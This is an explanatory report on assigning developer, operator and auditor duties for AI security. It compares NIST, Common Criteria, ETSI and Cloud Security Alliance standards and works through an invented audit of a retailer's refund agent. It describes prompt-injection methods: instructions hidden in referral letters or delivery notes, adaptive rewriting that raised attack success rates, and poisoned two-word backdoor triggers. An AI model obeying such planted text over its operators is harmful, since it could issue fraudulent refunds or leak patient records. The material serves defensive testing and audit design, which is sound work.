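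That outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the 2026 fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

The outline does not change the division of work. Its one worked example from the developer-testing family is SA-11(2), on threat modelling. NIST keeps the control's wording and changes only the accompanying discussion, where it advises developers to keep track of threats and of vulnerabilities in the model, its data sets and its tools.

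NIST's selected and proposed controls include neither SA-11(3) nor CA-2(1). The omission of CA-2(1) matters little, because the outline assumes that organisations have already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes it. The omission of SA-11(3) matters more, because an organisation that followed both the baseline and the outline would not be required to get an independent check of the model developer's evidence, even though it might be unable to inspect the model itself. NIST says that the list is incomplete, so it could still add SA-11(3).

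A change is more likely in the planned volume for AI developers. NIST has suggested that this volume map SP 800-53 to its existing guidance for AI developers, including draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The mapping could show developers which of their current practices satisfy which controls, but it wouldn't by itself determine who checks them.

### What a single letter leaves out

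Both standards are far more informative than a D, V or D/V beside a requirement:

| Question | Common Criteria | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer hand over? | The C sentences specify it | SA-11 requires evidence of testing; the organisation sets the depth and coverage |
| Does the checker run its own tests? | Yes, at every assurance level | The assessment plan settles it; SA-11(3) requires only a check of the developer's plans and evidence |
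| How strong an attacker must the system resist? | The AVA_VAN grade names one | The organisation decides |
| Who oversees the checker? | The certifying authority | The authorizing official, who approves the plan and the degree of independence |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The buyer | The authorizing official |

Common Criteria is more precise than SP 800-53, which leaves many blanks for the organisation to fill in, including the definition of independence in SA-11(3). One agency might require an outside laboratory while another accepts a colleague from the next department, and both could report that they had implemented the control. NIST leaves these blanks because it can't know in advance how much risk each government system carries.

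OWASP could have split its requirement to screen tool responses into three sentences, in the Common Criteria style. The D sentence would require the builder to test the filter, the C sentence would require a list of the attacks tried and the proportion that got through, and the E sentence would require the auditor to repeat some of those attacks and invent others. This would be much clearer than D/V, but it would turn the 191 requirements into 573 instructions, which small companies might never read.

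### The price of precision

The main criticism of Common Criteria is that evaluations are slow, require too many documents and apply to only one version of a product. Persson concedes much of this. Almost every assurance requirement needs documentation that one person must write and another must evaluate, and Persson says these requirements take up the time and effort in an evaluation. The evaluator also needs the documents in order, so one late document can delay all the work after it. For example, testing can't start until the evaluator has the design documents.

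Persson replies that a competent developer should already have most of the documents. Common Criteria accepts evidence in almost any format, except for the security target, so developers can submit what they have and fill the gaps. This answer suits a smart card company that keeps careful design records better than a start-up that hasn't written down most of its design.

A more direct remedy is to standardise the evaluation. A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and its writers can specify the tests as well. The laboratory then has less to plan, and buyers can compare results more easily. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria added a part on writing evaluation methods for this purpose. It provides for each method to state what the developer must supply and what skills the evaluator needs (ISO/IEC, 2022). France and Germany also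 have separate schemes in which the laboratory works to a fixed time limit.

Shorter evaluations also have drawbacks. If the profile's writers choose the tests, the evaluator has less freedom to follow a suspicion, and developers know what to prepare for. Prepared tests are probably adequate for catching known mistakes, but they are less effective for prompt injection because attackers keep inventing new wordings.

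Certificate maintenance covers new versions of a certified product. When the developer changes the product, it analyses the effect of the changes and sends the analysis to the certifying authority. If the authority agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. Major changes go back to a laboratory, which can reuse any earlier results that still hold. This saves a great deal of work, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether its own changes matter.

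### Why certificates suit changing models badly

Maintenance depends on showing that a change left most of the product unchanged. If the gateway's maker redesigns a help screen, it can use the source code to show that the authorisation rules are identical. A company that retrains a model usually can't make this kind of argument, because training can alter every weight, and nobody can yet read the weights well enough to show that the model's resistance to attack is unchanged. NIST's outline warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. An authority that took this warning seriously would have to treat most model updates as major.

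Evaluation may also be too slow to keep up with new models. If an evaluation takes six months and the provider releases a new model every two months, three newer models will be available by the time the certificate arrives. The customer must then choose between the certified model and a newer, unevaluated one that may resist attacks better. Buyers of ordinary certified software face the same choice when a security patch creates an unevaluated version, but less often if the product changes slowly.

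A developer could avoid much of this by certifying the gateway without the model. In the security target, the developer would treat the model as an untrusted part of the gateway's environment and claim only what the gateway enforces regardless of what the model does. The certificate could then remain valid through any number of model updates, but it would not cover which permitted calls the agent chooses to make.

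Repeated assessment in the style of SP 800-53 is a better fit for the model itself. CA-2 has the organisation set how often to reassess its controls, and lets it reuse old results only to the extent that they are still valid. NIST's outline for predictive AI adds vulnerability scans at deployment, at regular intervals and after any "significant" change to the model or the process that produces it. The outline doesn't define "significant", so each organisation would have to decide which updates need a new scan.

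## Who is the developer when a system is built on someone else's model?

A system built on someone else's model often has several developers. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that books appointments from a small software firm, which rents the underlying model from a large AI company. The AI company built the model, the software firm built the chatbot, and the hospital connected it to patient records. A requirement addressed to "the developer" could mean any of the three.

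Two AI standards address this by dividing duties among the companies before any auditor is involved. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) is a European standard from December 2025. The AI Controls Matrix comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and its version 1.1 dates from June 2026.

### ETSI's five groups

EN 304 223 contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard began as a technical specification and became a full European standard after a consultation in more than 30 countries. A companion guide applies it to specific cases, including a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments.

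ETSI divides everyone involved into five groups:

| Group | Definition, in short | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Create or adapt an AI model or system | The AI company and the software firm |
| System Operators | Deploy a model or system in their infrastructure, or maintain it | The hospital, and the software firm if it runs the chatbot under contract |
| Data Custodians | Control who may use the data, and its integrity | The hospital for patient records, the AI company for training data |
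| End-users | Use the system | Patients and booking staff |
| Affected entities | People and technologies that the system doesn't affect directly | A relative who drives the patient to the appointment |

None of the five is an auditor. "Developer" here covers both the model provider, which trains and distributes the model, and the application provider, which builds a product on it.

One organisation can hold several roles. In an example from AI News, a bank that fine-tunes an open-source model is both a Developer and a System Operator. The hospital would also become a Developer if it trained the chatbot further on its own records.

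For 12 of the 13 principles, ETSI notes whom the principle "primarily applies to", which it explains as responsibility for implementation. OWASP gave no such explanation for its D and V. But ETSI's notes hardly distinguish between the groups. Eleven list both Developers and System Operators, and three of those also list Data Custodians. Only the note for the principle on documenting data, models and prompts lists Developers alone.

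Most of the numbered provisions under each principle state who has to act. EN 304 223 resembles Common Criteria in this respect, since each Common Criteria letter applies to a single sentence. A company that wants to know its duties can skip the notes and read the provisions.

### Who must test, and who need only share

ETSI's drafting rules give "shall" and "should" different meanings. A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. The difference matters a great deal in the principles on supply chains, documentation and testing:

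| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it | Developers and System Operators | Shall |
| Justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model | System Operators | Shall |
| Make sure that everything released has gone through security testing | Developers | Shall |
| Test the system before deployment, with Developers' support | System Operators | Shall |
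| Share test findings with System Operators | Developers | Should |
| Make design documents available to System Operators and Data Custodians | Developers | Should |
| Use independent security testers | Developers and System Operators | Should |

The first duty is valuable because it stops the software firm from simply relying on the AI company's published scores. The firm can carry it out even with a rented model, by sending the test questions through the interface. But to re-run an evaluation, the firm needs to know what the evaluation was, and the AI company is only advised to share its findings.

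The hospital has a similar problem, because it has to test the chatbot before patients use it and would test better if it knew which attacks had already worked. ETSI requires Developers to tell System Operators about any threats the Developers can't resolve, but this duty doesn't cover a weakness that the software firm believes it has fixed, so the hospital might never learn to test for it.

Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they hand over. A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets the recipient confirm that a file is the one the Developer released. This protects a company that downloads a model, but not one that rents a model and never receives a file.

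ETSI only recommends independent testers, and doesn't specify whom they should be independent of. A company that built and ran its own chatbot could therefore meet every "shall" in EN 304 223 without an outsider testing it. In the hospital example, the hospital's testing would at least be a second-party assessment of the software firm's work.

### The separate document for assessors

EN 304 223 omits the auditor partly because ETSI planned to cover assessment in a companion document, TS 104 216. The standard's introduction refers readers to that document for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. But after the standard was published, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the companion as still in development. ETSI had set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to adopt EN 304 223.

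European standards normally keep the two subjects apart. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* describes a rule that requirements on who does the assessing belong in a separate document. A developer checking its own system, a customer, or an outside laboratory can then use the same list of requirements. The rule doesn't bind ETSI, which is a different standards body, but the reasoning probably applies there too.

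TS 104 216 may resemble an assessment method that ETSI published in 2023 for home gateways, the boxes that connect a household to the internet. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, the 2023 method defines test cases and assessment criteria for each provision, and suppliers, user organisations and independent laboratories can all use it. If ETSI follows that pattern for AI, assessors will get a common method, but companies will still have to decide which kind of assessor to use.

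In January, ETSI also launched a specification for continuous, automated conformity assessment. It argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining (ETSI, 2026). Continuous assessment would help when frequent model changes make product certificates out of date, but somebody still has to set up the automated checks and judge the results.

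### Separate instructions for each company

The Cloud Security Alliance divides builders into more roles than ETSI does. It distinguishes model providers from application providers, and also has roles for cloud companies and for providers of "orchestrated" services, which sit between models and applications. The hospital would be an AI customer.

Each control in the matrix is a short statement that is the same for every role. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidelines for each role on how to implement the control, and further guidelines on how to audit it. The auditing guidelines include *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The company and its auditor therefore each have instructions, which OWASP's D/V label did not provide.

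This approach makes the implementation guidelines very repetitive. They cover 18 domains, and much of the text is the same for every provider. A small firm has to search through pages of general advice on governance and training to find the one paragraph that applies only to it.

### Input validation at two companies

For example, control AIS-09, on input validation, requires every provider to "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary" any input that contains an attack, is likely to cause a failure or leads to unwanted behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the details for model providers, and the Alliance has a matching paragraph for application providers.

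| | Model provider | Application provider |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to validate | Training data, inputs to the model, requests through its interface | Users' inputs, login data, the application's own interfaces |
| Examples of attacks | Data poisoning, model inversion | Cross-site scripting, SQL injection |
| Examples of failures | Biased datasets | Invalid inputs |
| OWASP guidance to follow | The top ten risks for language models | The ASVS, for web applications |
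| What the auditor looks for | Defences in the model against manipulative wording, unusual tokens, embedded code, and attacks in other languages or in images and sound | Defences in the application against much the same attacks |

In model inversion, an attacker works out private training data from the model's answers. Two much older attacks on websites are cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's code in another user's browser, and SQL injection, which passes the attacker's commands to a database. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

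The instructions for building a system don't match those for auditing it. An application provider that read only its own paragraph would protect its website against two familiar web attacks. Its auditor would use a list of attacks on language models and expect to see reports from red teaming, in which testers attack the system as a real adversary would. The provider's paragraph mentions neither the attacks on language models nor red teaming.

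A careful firm would probably avoid this surprise, because the duty is there, though a hurried reader could easily miss it. The Cloud Security Alliance's shared guidelines for all providers also recommend simulated attacks and refer to OWASP's top ten for language models. Application providers also have to filter prompts under another control, AIS-11, which sets security boundaries for agents.

The mismatch is reversed for the model provider, which is supposed to validate its training data and guard against poisoning, while the auditor's steps for AIS-09 deal only with attacks on the finished model. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors look at data poisoning under AIS-02 and AIS-05, so an audit of the whole matrix would cover it. But an auditor hired to check only AIS-09 could pass a company that had never examined its training data.

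### Can a company answer for a model it only rents?

The blog post complained that OWASP's April draft asks the impossible of companies that rent their models, and a critic could say the same of these standards. The software firm sends text to the AI company's servers and gets text back, so it can't build model-level controls or find out whether they exist.

The Cloud Security Alliance answers half of this question well by holding an application provider accountable for controls "within its own infrastructure" and in the products it develops. The provider is therefore not expected to clean the training data of the company that built the model.

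ETSI's answer is less clear because both companies are Developers. One provision adjusts the duty to check and clean data according to each party's access. Another requires Developers to document how they obtained any public training data, without adjusting for access. The sensible reading is that this duty belongs to whoever collected the data, but ETSI does not state this explicitly.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer, because the software firm's product and the hospital's patients depend on the model's defences even if the firm isn't responsible for them. The firm can ask for audit reports, negotiate contract terms and run its own tests.

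#### Reports from the supplier's auditors

The usual solution is for the AI company to hire an auditor and show the report to its customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to get the provider's report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise any concerns. It also advises them to track how the provider fixes critical findings and verify that the fixes work for their own systems.

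For some controls, a report like this is the best evidence a customer can get. The hospital can't verify whether thieves could copy the model's weights, or whether the AI company checked where its training data came from, because doing so requires inside access.

A report can be accurate and still irrelevant. The common types, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, come from general information security, which is presumably why the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether AI-specific risks were in scope. For model providers, it has them confirm that the scope included the training environment and data pipelines. The hospital would learn almost nothing about prompt injection from a report that covers only the AI company's offices and staff accounts.

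Reports also lose detail as they pass along the chain. The software firm's auditor may see only a summary of the report on the AI company, and the hospital may see only that the software firm's auditor was satisfied. The Cloud Security Alliance tries to counter this by having customers evaluate the whole supply chain, including the companies their suppliers rely on. The chain can be longer than three companies, and ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is a separate standard for the computers that AI runs on.

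#### Terms in the contract

A contract can turn ETSI's recommendations into obligations. The software firm could require the AI company to share its test findings, which ETSI recommends that Developers do. The firm could also require the company to give early access to new versions and keep old ones available for a while, which ETSI mentions as ways to help System Operators cope with changes to a model.

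This only works for a customer with some bargaining power. A national health service could probably negotiate such terms, while a firm with ten employees would more likely have to accept the AI company's standard terms. The hospital is in an even weaker position because its contract is with the software firm, and it may have no agreement with the AI company.

A contract is also weaker evidence than a report. When auditors follow the Cloud Security Alliance and check whether contracts specify compliance with particular standards, they learn only what a supplier has promised. If the supplier broke that promise, the hospital might be able to claim compensation, but its patients' records would already have been exposed.

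#### Tests of the combined system

The software firm can also run test attacks on its own chatbot with the rented model in place. These tests provide the most direct evidence of how the product behaves, including evidence about prompt injection that the two companies' separate reports can't supply.

Suppose the firm's filter misses 10% of malicious messages, and the model on its own obeys 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks will succeed. If the model obeys exactly the messages that the filter misses, 10% will succeed, and if it obeys none of those messages, no attacks will. The separate reports would be identical in all three cases, so only a test of the whole chatbot can show which one applies. These figures hold only if the model is as resistant inside the chatbot as it was in the AI company's tests, where it had neither the firm's instructions nor access to a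 booking system.

Testing a model from outside is a poor way to find rare, deliberate flaws. Suppose someone poisoned the training data so that the model reveals patient records whenever a message contains two particular words in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion such pairs, and at one test a second the firm would need about 79 years to try them all. Running many tests at once would shorten this, but an attacker could easily choose a longer phrase.

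The objection holds for poisoned data and stolen weights, where the software firm has to rely on someone who has inside access. It is much weaker for prompt injection, because the firm can test for it directly. The firm can also limit the damage from flaws it can't find. Under ETSI's standard, Developers and System Operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function. For example, a chatbot that can open only the current patient's record can't leak other patients' records, whatever flaws the model has.

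### How a requirement falls between two companies

Input validation in the hospital's chatbot might have to handle a referral letter in which someone has hidden an instruction for the model to cancel every appointment that afternoon. Another clinic's computer system sends the letter, and the chatbot reads it to book the patient in.

The AI company has trained its model to resist hidden instructions and tested it against a large collection of attacks, none of which involved a booking system. The software firm carefully filters what patients type but not the letters, because they come from other clinics and because the firm assumes the model can handle prompt injection. The shared guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance include data feeds among the inputs to validate, but the paragraph for application providers doesn't mention data feeds.

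Both companies could then pass an audit. The AI company's auditor would find defences in the model and records of red teaming. The software firm's auditor might type a range of attacks into the chat window and see the filter stop them. The hospital would read about prompt injection in both reports and reasonably conclude that someone had dealt with it.

None of these people has been especially careless. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, each provider must audit its systems within its own scope of responsibility, but the letter passes from one provider's scope into another's. A good auditor at the software firm would ask what the model reads besides the chat window. The auditing guidelines are broad enough to allow that question, though they don't specifically call for it.

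Standards for testing can have the same gap. According to KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, ETSI's 2024 report on security testing for AI covers individual AI components. ETSI acknowledges in the report that the integration of those components also needs testing, but does not cover it.

ETSI's EN 304 223 comes closer to closing the gap because it requires the System Operator to test before deployment. Whoever has that role can't cite the AI company's tests as a reason to skip their own. But the definition of System Operator includes both organisations that deploy AI in their own infrastructure and businesses that deploy it for them under contract. If the software firm hosts the chatbot, it and the hospital could each believe the other is the operator.

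System Operators must tell End-users before they update a model, but Developers are expressly required to notify System Operators only of security updates. For other changes, ETSI only recommends that Developers help System Operators evaluate and respond to them. If the AI company replaces the model overnight, the hospital could be required to notify its patients before it knows about the change itself.

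The best remedy in either standard is the Cloud Security Alliance's advice that customers document who audits what across the supply chain and define where each party's duties to implement and validate controls begin and end. For the referral letter, the documented duties might be for the software firm to screen all documents from other clinics, and for the hospital to test the chatbot with malicious letters before launch and after every change of model. The software firm would also have to pass on any notice of a new model, since the AI company may not know that the hospital exists.

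## How does one requirement travel from design to audit report?

The case and figures in this section are invented. A furniture retailer builds a customer-service agent on a model rented from a supplier. The agent looks up orders, checks deliveries in the courier's system and issues refunds of up to $200 without human approval. Shoppers can type a note for the driver, such as "leave with a neighbour", and the courier's system returns that note to the agent with the delivery status. A fraudster could use the same field to tell the agent to refund the order.

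The retailer therefore requires the application to screen every tool response for prompt injection before the model reads it. OWASP's AISVS contains a similar requirement, as does a set of controls from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. The FINOS controls also require the application to block or clean any input in which it detects an attack.

Two engineers build the agent, the head of customer service owns it, and an outside security laboratory is the auditor.

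| Step | Who acts | What they may see | What they must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The owner writes the claim; the auditor challenges it | The list of tools, past incidents | The auditor must not choose the tolerable failure rate; the owner must not narrow the claim after seeing results |
| Implementation | The engineers | Their own code, prompts and logs | Rely on the model to spot attacks in what it reads |
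| Developer's tests | The engineers | Everything they built, and published attacks | Look at the auditor's tests, or delete failed runs |
| Handover | The engineers supply what the auditor requests | The auditor sees documents, code, logs and a test copy of the agent | The engineers must not pick the samples; the auditor must not touch real orders |
| Audit tests | The auditor | The same, but the engineers' tests only after writing its own | Let the engineers adjust the screen during the tests |
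| Finding | The auditor | All the evidence | Design the repair |
| Repair | The engineers | The finding and how to reproduce it, but not the other attacks | Close the finding themselves |
| Retest | The auditor | The changed code and the new release | Repeat only the attacks that the engineers have seen |
| Report | The auditor writes it; the owner decides whether to run the agent | The full record | The auditor must not claim more than the evidence supports; the owner must not edit the verdict |

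### Writing a claim that someone can test

The requirement that an agent be "safe from prompt injection" is too vague to test. According to Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a testable claim specifies the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions and the acceptable result. They drew 43 audit requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet measured how well the requirements work in real audits.

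The retailer's claim could read:

> In release 4.2, running on the supplier's September model, text that an outsider plants in a tool response causes an unauthorised refund in fewer than 1% of trials. The screen blocks fewer than 2% of harmless responses.

The owner sets both limits, because they are decisions about risk. Without the limit on false alarms, a screen that blocked everything would pass. False alarms are a problem even for strong models. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models detect injections in web pages. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it flagged about 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. At the lower rate, an agent that read 10,000 harmless tool responses a day would lose about 1,400 of them.

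The scope should also list what the audit leaves out and why. The retailer excludes photographs because its agent can't open them. The auditor should check that this is true, since attackers can hide instructions in images too.

### Building the screen and testing it in-house

The engineers have what *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls grey-box access. They can see the prompts, logs and tool calls of their own system, but not the model's weights or training data. Since they can't retrain the model to resist hidden instructions, they put a small, separate classifier between the tools and the model.

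Telling the main model to watch for attacks as it works would be cheaper, but Chen and colleagues found that a model can recognise an attack when asked about it and still follow it in the middle of a task. They had 15 models carry out tasks on pages that contained injections, and separately asked each model whether the same pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it had correctly flagged that injection in the separate test.

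The classifier should also receive text in the same format the model receives. When Chen and colleagues converted web pages to Markdown, a simple text format, detection rates fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack, even though the conversion left the injections intact.

The engineers then run 2,000 published attacks, and the classifier blocks 1,960 of them. Engineers are the best people to find ordinary mistakes because they know which parts of the code are fragile and can fix a fault within the hour. The 40 misses must stay in the records because they help the auditor decide where to look. They don't necessarily disprove the claim, since the model may ignore an injection that the classifier lets through.

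### What each kind of access allows

Researchers usually describe an auditor's access by how much of the model's internals the auditor can see. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access means sending inputs and studying the outputs, while white-box access extends to the model's weights and internal activity. Access to source code, documents and logs is called "outside-the-box" access, and an auditor can have it with or without seeing inside the model.

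| Access | What the auditor can learn about the retailer's agent | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether particular attacks lead to a refund | Whether the classifier or the model stopped an attack that failed |
| Documents and logs | What the engineers intended, and whether the classifier ran on past responses | Whether the documents match the software, and whether the logs are complete |
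| Source code and settings | Every route by which a tool response can reach the model | How the model reacts to an injection that gets through |
| Model weights | Possibly some of the reasons why the model obeys certain injections | How the retailer's own software handles tool responses |

The retailer can grant all of this except the weights, which only the supplier has. Source code is especially useful because the requirement covers "every" tool response. Black-box trials can reveal an unscreened response, but they cannot show that every response is screened. Someone who reads the code can trace each route a response can take, including what happens after an error.

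*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no single party has a complete view. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The auditor should therefore ask for customers' refund complaints as well as the engineers' records.

The auditor also chooses which days' logs to read, because the engineers might innocently pick a quiet week in which everything worked.

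### Checking that the list is complete

The engineers give the auditor a list of 14 tools. Before taking a sample, the auditor has to check whether the list is complete.

The Cloud Security Alliance calls this "population verification" in its guidelines for auditing model providers. The auditor gets a full inventory of the models and compares it with the training job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. For companies that build applications, its steps for the same control only have the auditor ask for sample artifacts. An auditor of the retailer would do better to use the stricter procedure.

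To find tools missing from the list, the auditor has to start with the logs and look for each tool on the list. Starting with the list and looking for its tools in the logs confirms only that the listed tools exist. Here, the logs show calls to a fifteenth tool, a warranty lookup that the marketing department added for a trial. Its responses go straight to the model.

The warranty lookup was not on the list of 14 tools, so no sample from that list could have included it. Even if it had been listed, a random sample of five out of 15 tools would have missed it two times in three. NIST treats a representative sample as only the "basic" level of coverage, and the auditor can easily check all 15 tools.

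A tool that bypasses the gateway may be missing from the gateway's logs too, so the auditor should also compare the list with records the engineers didn't produce, such as invoices from outside services.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

The auditor now uses all three of NIST's methods on the classifier. Examining means studying documents, code, settings and records. The design document shows that responses from every listed tool pass through the classifier, and the logs from an ordinary Tuesday show the same.

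Interviewing means asking the people who do the work. The auditor asks the on-call engineer what happens during a big sale and learns that the classifier slows down. If screening takes more than two seconds, the application passes the response to the model unscreened so that customers don't have to wait. The engineers added this rule one busy weekend and never updated the design document.

An interview is weak evidence by itself, because people forget things and want to appear competent, but it is a quick way to find out what to check. The auditor confirms the two-second rule in the code and then tests it by slowing the classifier down.

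Testing means running the system and comparing its behavior with the required behavior. As in Sion and April's framework, the auditor writes its first 300 attacks from the requirement alone, before opening the engineers' test files. The auditor pairs each malicious response with a harmless one that is identical except for the injection, as Chen and colleagues did with their web pages. One run can then measure both missed attacks and false alarms. After reading the code, the auditor adds 50 attacks for the two-second rule.

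With the classifier at normal speed, none of the 300 attacks produces a refund. The logs show that the classifier missed six of them and that the model ignored all six. The classifier also blocks one of the 300 harmless twins. With the classifier slowed down, 20 of the 50 attacks produce a refund.

### What 300 clean trials can show

No successes in 300 trials doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose that each attack has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

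(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is about 3/*n*. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 300 trials are therefore just enough to support the retailer's 1% limit, as long as the classifier runs at normal speed. A single success would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%. By the same calculation, the one false alarm among 300 harmless responses gives an upper bound of 1.6%, within the retailer's 2% limit.

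The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor had reached 300 runs by writing 30 attacks and running each one ten times. If each attack either always works or always fails, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the share of attacks that work is 9.5%. Splitting 300 trials evenly across 15 tools leaves only 20 per tool, so the bound for any one tool is about 14%, even though the bound for the whole set is 1%.

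### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but a real attacker can try one wording, see what happens and try a better one.

Suppose there are a million ways to word an injection, and 100 of them always work while the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.01%, so 300 wordings chosen at random would all fail about 97% of the time. The auditor's bound of 1% would be correct, but an attacker who found one of the 100 could use it on every order.

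Chen and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by testing seven agents on 1,024 tasks, using injections that came mostly from live websites. The injections in their original wording succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against the agent that ran on GPT-5.5. An auditor could have used that result to report an upper bound of about 1%. The success rate rose to 65% when the researchers had an attacking program rewrite each failed injection in response to what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts per task.

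More attempts explain part of that increase, but 64 independent attempts at 0.49% each would have succeeded on only about 27% of tasks, so the rewriting probably helped a great deal. Attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and on 79% to 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, such as by issuing a refund, succeeded less often, on 29% of such tasks against GPT-5.5 and 8% against Sonnet 5. These agents had no separate classifier in front of them, so the retailer's agent might do better.

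The auditor should also run adaptive attacks and report how much effort went into them. If it attacks 100 different tasks this way and fails every time, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate of that method, with that number of attempts, on similar tasks. The bound doesn't apply to a more skilful attacker.

Sometimes an adaptive attack fails because the attacking program doesn't work well. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, tests an automated attacker that learns from its successes. The attacker never succeeded against most of the defences, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

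### Finding, repair and retest

The auditor reports two findings: the warranty tool has no screening, and responses get through unscreened when the classifier is slow. Each finding includes the steps to reproduce it and the required result. For the second finding, the required result is that no response reaches the model unscreened, however long the classifier takes. The engineers decide how to achieve this.

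They decide to withhold any response that the classifier hasn't cleared within two seconds. The head of customer service has to agree to this, because during a sale some customers will be told that their delivery status is unavailable. The engineers also route the warranty tool through the classifier.

They could also limit what the agent can do when an injection gets through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against policies outside the model. Across three applications, Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it did no better. That is encouraging, but only one such attack was tested. The retailer adds a rule that the agent can refund an order only after the customer confirms the request on a separate page.

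The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that each finding has a repair plan with an owner, a status, timestamps and evidence of completion, and that someone verifies the fix after deployment. The auditor therefore uses a test account to test release 4.3 as the retailer deploys it. It runs 50 new attacks with the classifier slowed down, and all of them fail. Alone, that result would support an upper bound of only about 6% on the attack success rate. But the auditor can also read the changed code and see that the application withholds the response whenever the classifier times out. The code and the trials together are much stronger evidence that the fix works than either would be alone.

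The auditor also writes and runs another 300 attacks at normal speed, because a repair can break something that used to work. This time the auditor includes the warranty tool. None of the attacks succeeds.

### The report

The main conclusion could read:

> Release 4.3, running on the supplier's September model, met the requirement on 12 November. None of 300 attacks caused an unauthorised refund (95% upper bound on the success rate: 1%). Two days of adaptive attacks also failed, but a longer or more skilful search might succeed. We did not examine the internal workings of the supplier's model. Our conclusion no longer applies if the model, the classifier or the list of tools changes.

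The sentence about the supplier's model follows a requirement that Owotogbe and colleagues added after their survey. Two practitioners had pointed out that the list neglected outside components. An audit should now identify those components, assess how a failure or change in one could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts its conclusion.

A report can also cite good evidence for the wrong claim. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) argues that black-box access alone doesn't show whether a report used the right evidence for its claims. Here, the first 300 attacks covered only the 14 listed tools. If the auditor had cited them as evidence about the warranty tool, the number would have been accurate but wouldn't have supported the conclusion. A reviewer can catch this error by tracing each conclusion back to the trials behind it.

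### Four ways the process breaks down

#### The developer picks the test set

The engineers might offer the auditor their 2,000 published attacks to save time. The classifier would do well on them, because the engineers adjusted it until it did. The audit would then show only that the classifier recognises the attacks used to adjust it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows how misleading a familiar test set can be. The best defences against a benchmark's fixed attacks let few through, but attackers who could revise their injections after seeing the results succeeded up to 50% of the time. The auditor should therefore base its verdict on attacks that the engineers haven't seen.

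#### The auditor designs the repair and then approves it

Suppose the auditor had recommended raising the time limit from two seconds to ten. The engineers would make the change, and the auditor would slow the classifier to five seconds, see it block every attack and close the finding. But a fraudster could write a delivery note so long that the classifier takes 12 seconds to process it. The auditor would be unlikely to test for this, because they had already assumed ten seconds was enough when they recommended it.

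If the retailer wants help with the design, it can hire the laboratory for that and have someone else do the retest.

#### Nobody retests after the supplier changes the model

In December, the supplier replaces the September model. The engineers haven't touched the classifier, so they assume nothing important has changed. The laboratory finished its contract in November. The supplier tested the new model, but not with the retailer's tools.

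The classifier missed six of the first 300 attacks and still misses about 2%. The September model ignored those six. If the new model obeys everything the classifier misses, the success rate will be about 2%, twice the retailer's limit, without any change to the retailer's code.

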